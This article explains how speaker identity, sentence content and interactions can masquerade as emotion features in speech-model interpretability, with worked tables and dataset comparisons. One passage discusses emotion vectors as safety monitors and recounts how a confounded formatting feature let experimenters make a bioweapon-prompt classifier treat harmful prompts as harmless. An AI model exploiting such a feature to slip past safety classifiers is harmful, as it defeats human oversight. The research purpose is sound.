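# Confound checks for emotion features in AI models: ruling out sentence content and speaker identity

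## Emotion features and the confounds that imitate them

An emotion feature is a signal inside an AI model that strengthens and weakens with an emotion, such as anger, in the speech or text the model takes in or produces. Researchers look for these features to learn how a model handles emotion, and some want to use them to monitor a model or control its output. To find them, researchers usually run recordings labelled by emotion through the model and pick out the signals that respond more to one label than to the others.

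Suppose a researcher does this with 100 angry clips and 100 neutral ones, and finds what looks like an imperfect anger detector, a feature that fires on 80 of the angry clips and 10 of the neutral ones. The researcher then checks who is speaking and finds that one actor recorded all 90 of those clips. The feature fires whenever he speaks, whatever his mood, and never for anyone else. The two counts could not have revealed this, because a real anger feature with 20 misses and 10 false alarms would produce the same numbers.

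The example is invented, but a real model has similar features. Diwan, Harwath and Choi (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Acoustic Features in Autoregressive Voice-Cloning TTS Models*, studied Qwen3-TTS, which copies a voice from a short sample and reads new text aloud in that voice. They drew 500 features at random from one layer, used a second AI model to describe what each one responded to, and kept the 92 whose descriptions passed three automatic checks. Of those 92, 72 described a kind of voice, such as a male narrator or a breathy female storyteller. Diwan and colleagues were not searching for emotion, and their voice features mostly cover groups of similar voices, whereas the invented feature covers one man. They also warn that voices may be easier to describe than other properties, which would inflate the share. Even so, a search for anger features in a model like this, using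 recordings by a handful of actors, could easily turn up voice features instead.

### From sound to activations

A digital recording is a long list of numbers, thousands for each second, that record air pressure. A speech model cuts the list into short slices and represents each slice by a vector, a list of perhaps a thousand numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. (The main part of Qwen3-TTS has 28 layers and vectors of 1,024 numbers.) Each layer combines information from other slices and adds its result to the vector, so the vector for a fraction of a second comes to reflect the surrounding word, the voice and the tone as well. The numbers at each layer are called the model's activations, and the running vector that the layers add to is called the residual stream.

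The numbers in an activation are not labeled with what they represent. *Disentangling Linguistic and Paralinguistic Information with Routed Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) points out that one activation in a speech encoder can carry the sounds of the words, the speaker's identity and the prosody (pitch, loudness, timing and voice quality) together. This mixture makes it hard to read or change one property separately from the others.

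A speech encoder turns sound into vectors that other programs use to transcribe speech or recognise speakers. *AudioSAE* (Aparin, Sadekova and colleagues, 2026) examined two well-known encoders, Whisper's and HuBERT. Whisper is a transcription system trained on 680,000 hours of speech in many languages, and the study used only its encoder half. HuBERT learned from 60,000 hours of English by predicting labels for hidden stretches of audio. The features found in HuBERT did not match those found in Whisper, so a feature found in one encoder may not exist in another.

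An audio-language model connects a speech encoder to a text language model through a projector, a small network that converts the encoder's vectors into a form the language model can process. The language model then answers questions about the recording. In *Separating Decision-Rule Misalignment from Readout-Coverage Limitations in Speech Language Models*, Peng and Nuchged (2026) gave five such models recordings from two collections and asked for one of four emotions. The models answered correctly 47% of the time on average. A linear classifier trained on the internal state at the point where the answer begins was right 75% of the time on speakers who were not in its training data. Much of the information about emotion inside the model therefore doesn't reach its answer, which is a good reason to look for emotion features in its activations.

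*Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Emotion Control in Text-to-Speech* (Du, Shi and colleagues, 2026) studies IndexTTS2, a text-to-speech system built on a language model. The language model receives a text and reference recordings for the voice and the style, then generates a sequence of speech tokens, each a code for a short piece of speech. A second module fills in the acoustic detail, and a third produces the sound wave. Researchers tend to look for emotion features in the language model, which runs before any sound exists. *Interpreting and Steering a Text-to-Speech Language Model with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports other features in a text-to-speech language model, including ones for single words, years, phonemes, gender, laughter, breaths and accent.

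Some systems both take in speech and produce it, so they belong to more than one kind. Zhao, Ulgen and colleagues (2026) studied three of these in *Neuron-Level Emotion Control in Speech-Generative Large Audio-Language Models*. They found that changing selected units in the language model shifted the emotion of the output speech, while the same kind of change in the later sound-producing modules had almost no effect.

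### Neurons, dictionary entries and averaged directions

In this literature, a feature is anything inside a model whose activation researchers treat as a signal of some property of the input or output. In practice, it is one of three kinds of object.

The simplest emotion feature is a neuron, a single unit in a layer, with one number as its activation at each step. In *Discovering and Causally Validating Emotion-Sensitive Neurons in Large Audio-Language Models*, Zhao, Schuller and Sisman (2026) counted a neuron as active whenever its activation was above zero, and computed how often each neuron was active on clips of each emotion. They then switched off the 0.5% of neurons most tied to one emotion. With the better two of their four selection methods, accuracy on that emotion fell by about 12 to 15 percentage points, while accuracy on the other emotions changed by less than two points on average.

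The trouble with neurons is that one of them often responds to several unrelated things. A common explanation, which Aparin and colleagues adopt, is that a model represents more properties than a layer has neurons, and so spreads each property over many neurons and uses each neuron for many properties. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to undo this packing. It is a separate network, trained to rewrite a model's activations as a few active entries from a large learned dictionary. In the version that Du and colleagues use, an activation vector x goes through two steps. The encoder computes

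z = Top_k( ReLU( W_enc (x − b_pre) + b_enc ) )

and the decoder rebuilds the vector as

x̂ = W_dec z + b_pre.

The encoder subtracts a learned offset, b_pre, multiplies the result by the matrix W_enc to get one score for each dictionary entry, and adds a second offset. ReLU replaces negative scores with zero. Top_k then keeps the k largest scores and sets the rest to zero, which gives z, the list of entry activations. The decoder multiplies each remaining activation by that entry's column of W_dec, a direction in the model's activation space, and adds up the results. Training adjusts the matrices and offsets to make the squared distance between x̂ and x small. Du and colleagues used a dictionary of 4,096 entries, with 32 active for each token. Because some entries in a dictionary this large tend never to activate, they added a second training term that trains idle entries to reconstruct what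 the active ones missed.

Each entry in the SAE's dictionary is a feature. The SAE is trained without reference to emotion, so someone has to label each feature by inspecting the clips that activate it, and the label can be wrong. Training also doesn't guarantee that voice and emotion will end up in separate features. *Disentangling Linguistic and Paralinguistic Information with Routed Sparse Autoencoders* notes that the dictionary depends on its size and on training choices. When Aparin and colleagues retrained the same SAE from a different random start, only somewhat more than half of the features reappeared.

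The third object needs labels from the beginning. A difference-in-means vector is the average activation over recordings of an emotion minus the average over neutral recordings. Kuli (2026), in *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels*, writes it for layer l as

v_l = mean(h_l | e) − mean(h_l | neutral),

where h_l is the activation at that layer and e the emotion. A researcher can measure how far a new recording's activation extends along this direction and read the result as the amount of that emotion. The subtraction is cheap and often works, but it keeps every average difference between the two sets of recordings, including a difference in who speaks. Equal numbers of clips per emotion do not remove the influence of particular voices either. Kuli built vectors for four emotions in Moshi, a model that listens and speaks at the same time, from 800 clips per emotion by ten speakers. About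 a third of the apparent similarity between the vectors for two different emotions turned out to come from the speakers that they shared.

Steering means raising or lowering a feature while the model runs, to see what changes in the output. To steer a neuron, researchers multiply its activation by a number above one or set it to zero. With an SAE, Du and colleagues add a constant α to the activations of the chosen entries, which is equivalent to adding α times their decoder columns to the residual stream; a negative α suppresses the emotion. With a difference-in-means vector, researchers add a scaled copy of the vector. Kuli's added vectors were 30% as long as a typical activation at Moshi's first layer, and about 22% and 7% (calculated from the published schedule) at the two deeper layers that received them.

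### Confounds and carriers

A confound is a property that varies with the emotion label in the data and can make a feature appear to respond to emotion. In the opening case, the confound is the actor's voice, which is linked to anger only because he happened to be cast in the angry recordings.

Pitch and loudness also vary with the label, but it would be a mistake to treat them in the same way, because they are part of how people express anger. Bänziger, Hosoya and Scherer (2015), in *Path Models of Vocal Emotion Communication*, analysed recordings of actors who performed emotions on meaningless sentences, so that listeners had only the voice to go by. Eight acoustic measures, covering pitch, intensity, duration and the spread of energy across frequencies, accounted for 58% of the link between the anger that German-speaking actors expressed and the anger that listeners perceived, and for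 37% with French-speaking actors. For happiness the figures were 4% and 27%. Pitch and loudness are carriers, meaning that the emotion changes them and the changes convey the emotion. Models use the same carriers. In *Tracing a Sparse Emotion-Control Circuit in LLM-Based Text-to-Speech* (2026), experimenters intervened on a few emotion-related components of a text-to-speech model. The anger setting raised pitch and energy and the sadness setting lowered both, as in the reference recordings. A feature that follows pitch and loudness may be a crude anger feature, since excitement raises them too, but unlike a feature for one actor's voice, it tracks part of how people express anger.

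If the same actor said the same sentence again in a different mood, a carrier of emotion would change but a confound such as the actor's identity would not, which helps tell the two apart.

Each feature has to be checked individually, because the same acoustic property can carry emotion or be a confound. Women's voices have a much higher pitch than men's on average, so Bänziger and colleagues rescaled every acoustic measure within each speaker before comparing emotions. A feature that fires when a voice rises above its own usual pitch is tracking a cue that carries emotion, whereas one that fires above a fixed pitch will mostly pick out women. Loudness is ambiguous too. Peng and Nuchged found that recording level alone could separate several pairs of emotions in their two collections of acted speech. Some of that separation may come from actors raising their voices in anger and some from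 the distance to the microphone or the volume setting, and the level alone isn't enough to tell these causes apart.

Sentence content, meaning the words rather than how someone speaks them, is harder to classify because words also express emotion. Whether it counts as a confound depends on the claim. If a researcher claims that a feature responds to anger in the voice, a response to the word "furious" read in a flat tone refutes the claim. A text model receives no voice, so the concern is only that the feature may follow a particular topic or phrase that happened to accompany the emotion in the examples.

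The model itself may also store voice and emotion together, a problem that better recordings would not remove. Text-to-speech systems often receive the voice as a speaker embedding, a vector computed from a recording by a network trained to tell voices apart. In one experiment in *Task-Vector Arithmetic for Emotional Expressivity Control in Language-Model-Based Text-to-Speech* (2026), a system received all the speech tokens of an angry recording together with a speaker embedding from a neutral one. The output was indistinguishable from ordinary neutral speech. The most likely explanation is that this system's speaker embedding also does much to determine the emotion. If so, it may be impossible to classify some of the system's features as representing only voice or only emotion.

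### What a wrong label does

A monitor built on the feature from the opening case would flag anger whenever the actor, or someone who sounded like him, asked a polite question, and it would miss everybody else's anger. Steering with the feature would push the output towards his voice, and a researcher listening only for anger might mistake the change for success.

Confounds matter more when emotion features are used as a safety measure. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (April 2026) proposes monitoring the vectors for states such as desperation or panic during training and deployment, as an early warning that a model is about to misbehave. If such a vector actually tracked a certain kind of wording, the monitor would raise false alarms on harmless text and could miss misbehavior that came with different wording.

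Something similar has already happened with a feature unrelated to emotion. Aparin and colleagues recount an experiment by Trenton Bricken and others, who trained a classifier on SAE features to recognise prompts about biological weapons. One feature it used responded to academic formatting, which the classifier had learned to treat as a sign that a prompt was harmless. Removing the feature made the classifier perform worse, as one would expect of a confound that helps on the data it comes from. The experimenters could also exploit the feature to make the classifier mistake harmful prompts for harmless ones.

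## How a sentence or a voice passes for an emotion

A voice or a sentence can pass for an emotion because it occurs with that emotion in the recordings, just as academic formatting passed for harmlessness in the bioweapons classifier. Two other errors are harder to notice. A feature may respond to anger only in one person's voice or in one sentence, which the average over all clips hides. Or the program that names the feature may label it with some other property that the feature's clips happen to share.

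### Speakers who recorded more of one emotion

A voice can pass for an emotion even when the imbalance between speakers is smaller than in the opening case, where one actor recorded most of the angry clips. Suppose a feature has a value of 10 for one actress and 0 for everyone else, and she recorded 30% of the angry clips and 20% of the neutral ones. The feature averages 3 on angry clips and 2 on neutral clips, so it appears to respond to anger. This false difference equals the feature's value for her multiplied by the gap between her two shares. Even a slight imbalance can therefore make a feature that responds strongly to one voice outscore a weak but genuine anger feature.

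Missing recordings can also make a feature for a voice look like a feature for an emotion. In EMO-DB, a collection of acted German speech by ten speakers, one speaker has no disgust clips and another has only one fear clip (Dietrich, 2026, *Beyond Acoustic Emotion Recognition*). A feature that responds to the voice of the speaker with no disgust clips would fire in every emotion except disgust, so it could easily be mistaken for a feature that disgust switches off.

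### Sentences that already imply the emotion

If the angry clips include "Get out of my house" and the neutral ones "The train leaves at nine", a feature for the words "get out" will separate them even if it ignores the voice. Natural conversation usually has this problem, because angry people mostly say angry things. *On the Contribution of Lexical Features to Speech Emotion Recognition* (2025) compared emotion recognisers that used only the spoken words with ones that used only the sound, and found that the words alone gave competitive and in some cases better results. A feature that responds to the words could therefore score as well on natural speech as one that responds to the voice.

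The labels can favour the words too, because whoever labels natural speech usually understands what the speaker is saying. On 51 segments of a speech in the German parliament, Dietrich compared emotion2vec, which judges emotion from the sound, with Google's Gemini, which received both the audio and a transcript. When the speaker said "Das ist wirklich peinlich" ("That is truly embarrassing"), emotion2vec classified the segment as happy, while Gemini rated its pleasantness −0.90 on a scale from −1 to +1. Across the speech, the two models' pleasantness ratings correlated at only 0.20, which could be chance. This is one speech by one politician, and Dietrich had to calculate emotion2vec's ratings with weights that nobody has validated for German political speech. Still, if a researcher used Gemini's ratings as labels, features that follow the meaning of the words would probably match them better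 than features that follow the tone.

### Anger in only one voice

An interaction occurs when the effect of one property depends on another. For example, a feature might respond to the rasp in one actor's voice when he is angry, but not when he is calm or when anyone else is angry. Such a feature tracks neither his voice nor anger in general.

Emotion recognisers seem to learn patterns of this kind. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Baah-Mensah and Owusu (2026) re-ran seven recognisers from five published papers on collections of acted speech, using test actors who either also appeared in the training clips or were new to the models. Accuracy was 6.9 to 63.1 percentage points lower with the unfamiliar actors, which they attribute to models memorising speakers. But the same actors record every emotion in these collections, so knowing who is speaking reveals little about the emotion. It helps a model mainly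 if the model has also learned how that actor sounds when angry, for example, which is an interaction between speaker and emotion. Several recognisers also trained on altered copies of clips from the easier test, which accounts for some of the drop. The recogniser with the smallest drop used no altered copies and relied on a pretrained speech encoder, but its accuracy still fell by 7 to 26 points.

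All the actors in EMO-DB read the same ten sentences, so a model can learn how one of those sentences sounds when sad without learning much about sadness. Dietrich, citing earlier work, reports that accuracy is typically 10 to 20 points lower on new sentences than on new speakers.

### Labels that name the wrong property

Diwan and colleagues used a version of Gemini to describe features. For each feature, they gave it five clips that strongly activated the feature and five that did not, and asked it to name the acoustic property that best separated the two groups. Suppose a feature responds to anger, but the five activating clips all happen to come from men with deep voices and the other five from women. Gemini could then label the feature "deep male voice", which separates the groups perfectly and is easy to hear. Conversely, it could label a feature for one man's voice "angry shouting"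 because he shouts in most of the five activating clips.

The labelling model may also be poor at recognising emotion. When Dietrich played all 535 EMO-DB clips to an earlier version of Gemini and let it name the emotion freely, its answer matched the emotion the actor intended only 30% of the time. It matched for none of the 46 disgust clips, although the model reported an average confidence of 0.82. Part of the mismatch comes from fitting free descriptions into seven fixed categories. But a model that does not recognise the emotion in a group of clips has to name something else they share.

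Diwan and colleagues also asked people to judge whether the labels fitted the clips. People's judgments agreed with the feature's activation 64% of the time for 50 features whose labels had passed the automatic checks and 51% of the time for 50 features whose labels had failed, compared with 50% for guessing. The checks pick out better labels, but a label that passes can still be a loose description of what activates the feature.

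### Three features with the same difference

An invented example shows why the usual comparison of averages cannot detect these problems. It has eight clips, four angry and four neutral. Both emotions use the same two sentences, with two clips of each, but speaker 1 recorded three of the angry clips and only one of the neutral ones.

| Clip | Emotion | Sentence | Speaker | Feature A | Feature B | Feature C |
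|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | angry | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | angry | 1 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 3 | angry | 2 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 4 | angry | 2 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 5 | neutral | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| 6 | neutral | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | neutral | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | neutral | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Feature A is 4 on every angry clip and 2 on every neutral one. Feature B is 4 when someone speaks sentence 1 angrily and 0 otherwise. Feature C is 4 for speaker 1 and 0 for speaker 2, whatever the emotion. The angry and neutral averages are 4 and 2 for A, 2 and 0 for B, and 3 and 1 for C. The difference is 2 for all three, so they would tie if we ranked candidate features by it.

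If speaker 2 records clip 4 and speaker 1 records clip 8, every combination of emotion, sentence and speaker occurs exactly once, so the set is fully crossed. Features A and B still show a difference of 2. Feature C now averages 2 on both angry and neutral clips, so its difference is 0. Balancing the recordings removes the voice feature's difference, but it doesn't change the result for the feature that responds to anger in only one sentence.

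An automatic label would not expose Feature B either. Suppose a model labelled all three features "angry speech". One of Diwan and colleagues' checks uses the label to predict which clips activate the feature, out of 10 that do and 10 that don't, and requires 75% accuracy. In the unbalanced set, three-quarters of the clips that activate Feature C are angry and three-quarters of those that don't are neutral, so the false label would be right 75% of the time, just enough to pass. In the crossed set, its accuracy would fall to 50%. For Feature B, the label would be right on all the activating clips and two-thirds of the others in both sets, an average of 83%. Diwan and colleagues drew their clips from a corpus with about 151,000 speaker labels, so an imbalance as severe as the one behind Feature C is unlikely in their study, but having many speakers does not protect against features like B.

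### Splitting the variance

The difference between B and A shows up when one asks how much of each feature's variation the emotion accounts for. In a crossed set, every reading is a sum of separate parts:

reading = overall mean + emotion effect + sentence effect + speaker effect + interactions.

An emotion's effect is the average for that emotion minus the overall mean, and sentence and speaker effects are calculated the same way. The interaction for a combination is what remains of its reading after subtracting the overall mean and the separate effects. Feature B has an overall mean of 1. It averages 2 on angry clips and 0 on neutral ones, so the emotion effects are +1 and −1. It also averages 2 on sentence 1 and 0 on sentence 2, so the sentence effects are +1 and −1 too. For sentence 1 spoken angrily, the mean and the two effects add up to 1 + 1 + 1 = 3. The actual reading is 4, so the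 interaction is +1.

To measure how much a feature varies, take each reading's distance from the overall mean, square it, and add up the squares over all eight clips. Feature A has a mean of 3, and every reading is 1 away from it, so the sum is 8. For B, two readings are 3 above the mean and six are 1 below it, which gives 2 × 9 + 6 × 1 = 24. For C, all eight readings are 2 away from a mean of 2, which gives 32. In a crossed set, the sum of squares divides exactly among the parts:

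| Feature | Angry minus neutral | Total sum of squares | Emotion | Sentence | Emotion × sentence | Speaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 2 | 24 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 32 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 32 |

Emotion accounts for all of A's variation, a third of B's and none of C's. A and B have the same emotion sum of squares, because it depends only on the difference between the two averages, but it is a smaller share of B's total.

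The division does not work on the unbalanced set, where emotion alone seems to account for 8 of Feature C's 32 and speaker alone accounts for all 32. These shares add up to 40, more than the total. Emotion seems to account for a quarter of the total if the researcher counts it first, but for none of it if the researcher counts speaker first.

Gaps in real data cause the same difficulty. Zhao, Koehn and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Emotion Neurons in Large Audio-Language Models*, looked for neurons that respond to an emotion across eight languages in four models. They scored neurons in two ways, either by pooling all the clips or by fitting separate effects for language and emotion and using the emotion effect. For the two models with data on every combination of language and emotion, the two methods chose almost the same neurons, with an average overlap of 0.98 out of 1. The other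 two models had recognised too few clips correctly to fill every combination, and the overlap fell to between 0.41 and 0.63.

### Interactions in real models

Neural networks often represent combinations separately from their parts, so Feature B is less contrived than it may look. In *Everyone Was Right*, Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied words such as "walk", which can be a noun or a verb. They split a language model's average activation for each use into an overall mean, a part for the word, a part for the grammatical class, and an interaction, which is whatever is specific to the combination, such as "walk" as a verb. In the final layers of six language models, the interaction made up 10 to 25% of the variation among these averages, while the shared difference between nouns and verbs made up 4 to 8%. When they compared subjects with objects instead, the two shares were about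 equal.

Houghton and colleagues also trained small networks on artificial languages in which the effects of word and class simply added up, with no interaction to learn. Networks with a ReLU step still developed a small interaction, which was distinguishable from zero in 45% of runs, compared with about 5% expected by chance. A feature that responds to a combination may therefore come partly from the network rather than from the recordings. These experiments concern grammar in text models, and whole activations rather than single features, so they do not show how often an emotion feature is like B.

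In their study of emotion neurons, Zhao and colleagues divided each neuron's activity into a baseline, a language effect, an emotion effect shared by all languages, and an interaction between language and emotion. Among the neurons that ranked highest for emotion, the shared effect accounted for 30 to 59% of the emotion-related variation, depending on the model, and the interaction accounted for the rest. Feature B would score 50% on a similar measure that leaves out the effect of the sentence alone. Many neurons that look like general emotion neurons may therefore respond to an emotion much more in some languages than in others.

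Each language in the study came from a single collection, so the interaction may reflect how people recorded the speech as much as the language itself. Some of the interaction may be real, since languages can differ in how their speakers express anger. A neuron that responds to anger only in Polish is a legitimate finding if the researcher claims no more than that.

Random variation can also look like an interaction. An emotion effect is averaged over all the languages, which cancels much of the noise, but an interaction is measured from a single combination of emotion and language. With eight languages, noise inflates the interaction about seven times as much as the shared effect, so Zhao and colleagues subtracted an estimate of the noise. Houghton and colleagues split their examples into two halves, measured the interaction in each, and counted only what the halves had in common. To make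 such corrections, a researcher needs repeated examples of each combination or an estimate of how much the readings vary by chance.

### What catches Feature B

Using more sentences makes a feature like B less likely to reach the shortlist. If it responds to anger in one sentence out of ten instead of one out of two, its average difference drops from 2 to 0.4, and emotion accounts for about 5% of its variation instead of a third. Adding sentences doesn't lower these numbers for a feature that still responds in half of them.

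The scoring rule also matters. Du and colleagues compared speech generated with the same text and voice in different emotions. Their score is the fraction of angry clips in which a feature fires at all, minus the same fraction for neutral clips. On the crossed set, Feature B would score 0.5. Feature A would score 0, because it fires on every clip and only its strength changes. A perfect score of 1 is much more informative, because it means the feature fired in every angry clip and in no neutral one. All six anger features that Du and colleagues selected scored 1, so none of them can be like B for the texts and voices in that set. They could still respond to some other property of the angry style recordings that the researchers used to set the emotion.

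When a feature has a middling score, researchers can compare the emotions separately within each sentence and each voice. The angry-minus-neutral difference is 2 in both sentences for Feature A, but 4 in sentence 1 and 0 in sentence 2 for Feature B. If the recordings contained only sentence 1, B would look like a better anger feature than A, and no calculation on those clips could correct the mistake. Researchers would have to test B on a sentence that wasn't used to choose it.

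## Choosing recordings and scoring candidates

A researcher needs recordings of several sentences and voices to detect a feature that responds to anger in only one sentence or one voice. The best-known collections of emotional speech differ widely in how many sentences and speakers they include.

| Collection | Speakers | Sentences | Emotions | What can still pass for an emotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
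| RAVDESS | 24 | 2 | 8 | Anger in one sentence |
| CREMA-D | 91 | 12 | 6 | Anger in one sentence, with a much lower score |
| EMO-DB | 10 | 10 | 7 | Anger in one voice or sentence; a voice, where clips are missing |
| ESD (English part) | 10 | 350 | 5 | Anger in one or two voices |
| IEMOCAP | 10 | Mostly different words for each emotion | 5 | Words; a voice |
| MSP-Podcast | More than 3,641 | Different words in nearly every clip | 8 | Words; a podcast's sound |

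In *Emotional voice conversion* (2021), Zhou, Sisman and colleagues surveyed 19 collections, including RAVDESS, CREMA-D, EMO-DB and IEMOCAP. Most had few speakers, few sentences or noisy recordings, so the team recorded a new one, ESD.

RAVDESS, CREMA-D, EMO-DB and ESD are fully crossed, at least by design, so the main remaining danger is an interaction like Feature B's. A feature that responds to anger in only one sentence shows a fraction of the difference shown by a feature that responds to anger everywhere: 1/2 in RAVDESS, about 1/12 in CREMA-D, 1/10 in EMO-DB and 1/350 in ESD. For a feature that responds to anger in only one voice, the fraction is 1/24 in RAVDESS, 1/91 in CREMA-D, and 1/10 in both EMO-DB and ESD.

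EMO-DB has ten speakers, ten sentences and seven emotions, which make 700 possible combinations, but it contains only 535 clips, so at least 165 combinations are empty. The clips are also spread unevenly across emotions, and Dietrich counted 127 angry ones and 46 disgusted ones. If a researcher sets aside only speakers, every test sentence has already appeared in training, which is why Dietrich argues that the ten fixed sentences make it impossible to test a model on new words. The researcher can also set aside three of the sentences, but that leaves seven for choosing features, and one odd sentence then counts for a seventh of the score.

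ESD is the best of these collections for separating emotion from words. Its English part has 17,500 studio recordings (10 speakers × 350 sentences × 5 emotions), but ten speakers is a small number, and the emotions don't include fear or disgust. Another ten speakers recorded ESD sentences in Chinese, which helps only if the researcher's claim covers both languages. The survey by Zhou and colleagues lists a collection with more speakers, in which 100 people act 50 Japanese sentences, but it isn't publicly available.

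A practical solution is to use CREMA-D for its variety of voices and ESD for its variety of sentences, and score features separately on each. Pooling the two would create a new confound. Only ESD includes surprise, so a feature that responds to the sound of ESD's studio would appear to respond to surprise.

### Acted and natural speech

The other two collections in the table are closer to conversation. IEMOCAP contains 12 hours of actors talking in pairs, partly from scripts and partly improvised. *Representation learning through cross-modal conditional teacher-student training for speech emotion recognition*, a 2021 paper that used the collection, reports 10,039 utterances from five sessions with two actors each. The words usually fit the emotion, as in most conversation. Zhou and colleagues note background noise and overlapping speech. If the actors interrupt each other more when they quarrel,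 a feature that responds to overlapping speech could score well for anger.

MSP-Podcast consists of speech from real podcasts. Its final release has 409 hours of speech, which the researchers found by using machine learning to search for emotional passages (*The MSP-Podcast Corpus*, 2025). At least five people then rated each clip, choosing an emotion category and scoring the clip on three scales (*How Language-Independent Are Emotional Attributes*, 2026). The labels therefore record the emotion listeners perceived, whereas labels in a crossed collection usually record the emotion the actor was trying to express.

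Emotion can be confounded with speaker identity even in a corpus with thousands of speakers, because most of them contribute little speech. *Word-Aligned Prosody Reflects Speaker Differences More Than Depression or PTSD Severity* (2026) looked for MSP-Podcast speakers with at least 100 usable utterances from two or more episodes, and found 99. This search ignored emotion, so probably fewer speakers have plenty of both angry and neutral speech. Without enough of both, a researcher cannot compare a person's angry voice with the same person's neutral one.

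One reason to use natural speech is that a monitor would have to work on it. Actors may rely on conventions that people don't follow in ordinary speech. Dietrich listened to EMO-DB and found that all the speakers paused longer in sad clips and spoke in staccato in angry ones. A feature that tracks those rhythms would pass every test on EMO-DB but might still miss a person who is quietly angry.

A feature that responds to an emotion in several natural collections can still be responding to words. Zhao and colleagues identified emotion neurons in audio-language models using one collection, then switched them off while the model processed another. Accuracy on the matching emotion often fell, although the effect was uneven and weakest for neutral speech. The three collections were IEMOCAP, MSP-Podcast and MELD, a set of conversations among several people. In all three, people use angry words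 when they are angry, so a neuron that responds to angry words would also transfer.

It therefore makes sense to choose features on crossed recordings and then check whether they also respond in natural speech. If a feature fails this check, the reason may be hard to find because the recordings can differ in several ways at once. *AffectDF* (2026) points out that ESD and MSP-Podcast differ in more than acting. ESD has repeated sentences read in a studio, while MSP-Podcast has unscripted speech in varied conditions, with different words and a different population of speakers. Any of these differences could explain the failure.

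### Generating every combination

A text-to-speech system can produce a much larger crossed set than actors could practically record. Du and colleagues had IndexTTS2 speak 400 English texts in every combination of seven emotions and 20 voices, which gave 56,000 clips. They trained their 4,096-feature SAE on the language model's activations as it generated this speech. They also tried an SAE with 10,240 features, but it spread emotion over more features that were harder to interpret, so they kept the smaller one.

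To score the features, they generated a separate set of 43,408 clips, divided equally among anger, happiness, sadness and neutral speech. The sentences describe everyday events without emotional language, such as "The train stopped at the next station." Each clip was also based on two recordings from IEMOCAP, a neutral one that set the voice and one in the desired emotion that set the style.

The style recording is the weak point of the design because it contains more than an emotion. In the example that Du and colleagues publish, the voice comes from IEMOCAP's first session and the angry style from its third, so two different actors supplied them. If only a few recordings supply the angry style, then anything peculiar to those recordings, such as the actor's way of speaking or background noise, accompanies anger in every text and every voice. A feature could then respond to those peculiarities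 instead of anger, even though the clips are balanced. A researcher can reduce this risk by using many style recordings from many actors for each emotion, and by scoring the features on style recordings that were not used to choose those features.

The model may also not produce the labelled emotion. Zhao and colleagues asked three speech-generating models to repeat neutral speech in a given emotion. One emotion recogniser found the requested emotion in 2 to 25% of the outputs, depending on the model. They therefore used only outputs in which the recogniser found that emotion and the words had barely changed. Their models and task differ from those of Du and colleagues, so IndexTTS2 may do much better, but a researcher should check.

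The way outputs are filtered also affects which features a researcher finds. Zhao and colleagues selected neurons twice, once with the recogniser deciding which outputs had succeeded and once with people deciding. Of all the neurons in either set, only 12% were in both on average across the four emotions, and 22% for anger. Both sets came mostly from the same layers, and steering with either had similar effects, so the two methods may have selected different neurons with the same function. It is equally possible that the recogniser favours particular voices or ways of speaking, and that some of the neurons selected with it track those.

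### The paired selectivity score

Written out for feature i and emotion e, the score that Du and colleagues use is an average over pairs of clips, one emotional and one neutral, with the same text and voice:

Δ_i(e) = (1/|D|) Σ_u [ f_i(e, u) − f_i(neutral, u) ].

Here u is one combination of text and voice, D is the set of all combinations, and |D| is their number. The term f_i(e, u) is 1 if the feature activates above zero at any token of the clip, and 0 otherwise. Each pair therefore contributes 1, 0 or −1. Most features scored close to 0. Du and colleagues kept the six highest-scoring features for each emotion.

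They chose this rule because an emotion usually lasts for a whole utterance, whereas a high peak may come from a single token. In an appendix, they compared it with two alternatives, one based on the strength of the activations and one that counts tokens instead of clips. They steered neutral speech with the six features that each rule selected, then used the emotion recogniser emotion2vec to measure how closely the result resembled typical recordings of the emotion.

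| Rule for choosing six features | Anger | Happiness | Sadness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fires anywhere in the clip | 0.912 | 0.885 | 0.880 |
| Strength of activation | 0.822 | 0.820 | 0.866 |
| Count of tokens | 0.825 | 0.811 | 0.864 |
| Six features at random | 0.892 | 0.813 | 0.858 |

The last row comes from their main steering experiment, but it is probably comparable to the others because the figures for their preferred rule are the same in both experiments. If so, the two alternative rules did about as well as random choice for happiness and sadness, and worse for anger. This supports the rule that Du and colleagues chose, but only as a way to find features that are useful for steering. It is weak evidence against confounds, because the typical recordings also came from IEMOCAP, so a feature that reproduces something else about IEMOCAP's angry recordings could score well too.

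The paired score has two weaknesses that better recordings would not remove. The first is that it hides interactions, as a difference between averages does. Suppose a feature never fires on neutral speech and scores 0.75 for anger across 100 sentences in each of 20 voices. It may fire on about three-quarters of the angry clips in every voice, or on all of them in 15 voices and none in the other five. Computing the score separately for each voice distinguishes these cases. If the feature missed clips at random, most of the 20 scores would fall within 0.09 of 0.75, so chance could not plausibly explain a voice with a score of 0.

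An interaction can also make a feature disappear from the ranking. If a feature fires on angry speech in women's voices and on neutral speech in men's, the pairs contribute 1 and −1, so the score is 0. It isn't a general anger feature, but it could still matter to someone studying how the model represents anger.

The other weakness is that the score depends on clip length. A feature that fires at random on a fraction p of tokens will fire at least once in a clip of n tokens with probability

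1 − (1 − p)^n.

A feature that fires at random on 1% of tokens will fire at least once in 63% of 100-token clips and 78% of 150-token clips. So if neutral clips are 100 tokens long and sad ones are 150, perhaps because the speaker pauses more, this feature will score about 0.15 for sadness even though it ignores emotion. Features in Du and colleagues' dictionary fire on 0.78% of tokens on average, because 32 of the 4,096 are active at a time. For clips of these lengths, the false score is largest at almost exactly that rate.

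However, length alone cannot produce a high score. With clips of 100 and 150 tokens, the false score never exceeds 0.15 for any p, and even doubling the length yields at most 0.25. The six anger features with scores of 1 must therefore respond to something other than length. Length is a more serious problem for features with low or middling scores, and for emotions whose best features score no higher than that. It can also lower the scores of genuine anger features, because people who speak faster when angry produce shorter clips.

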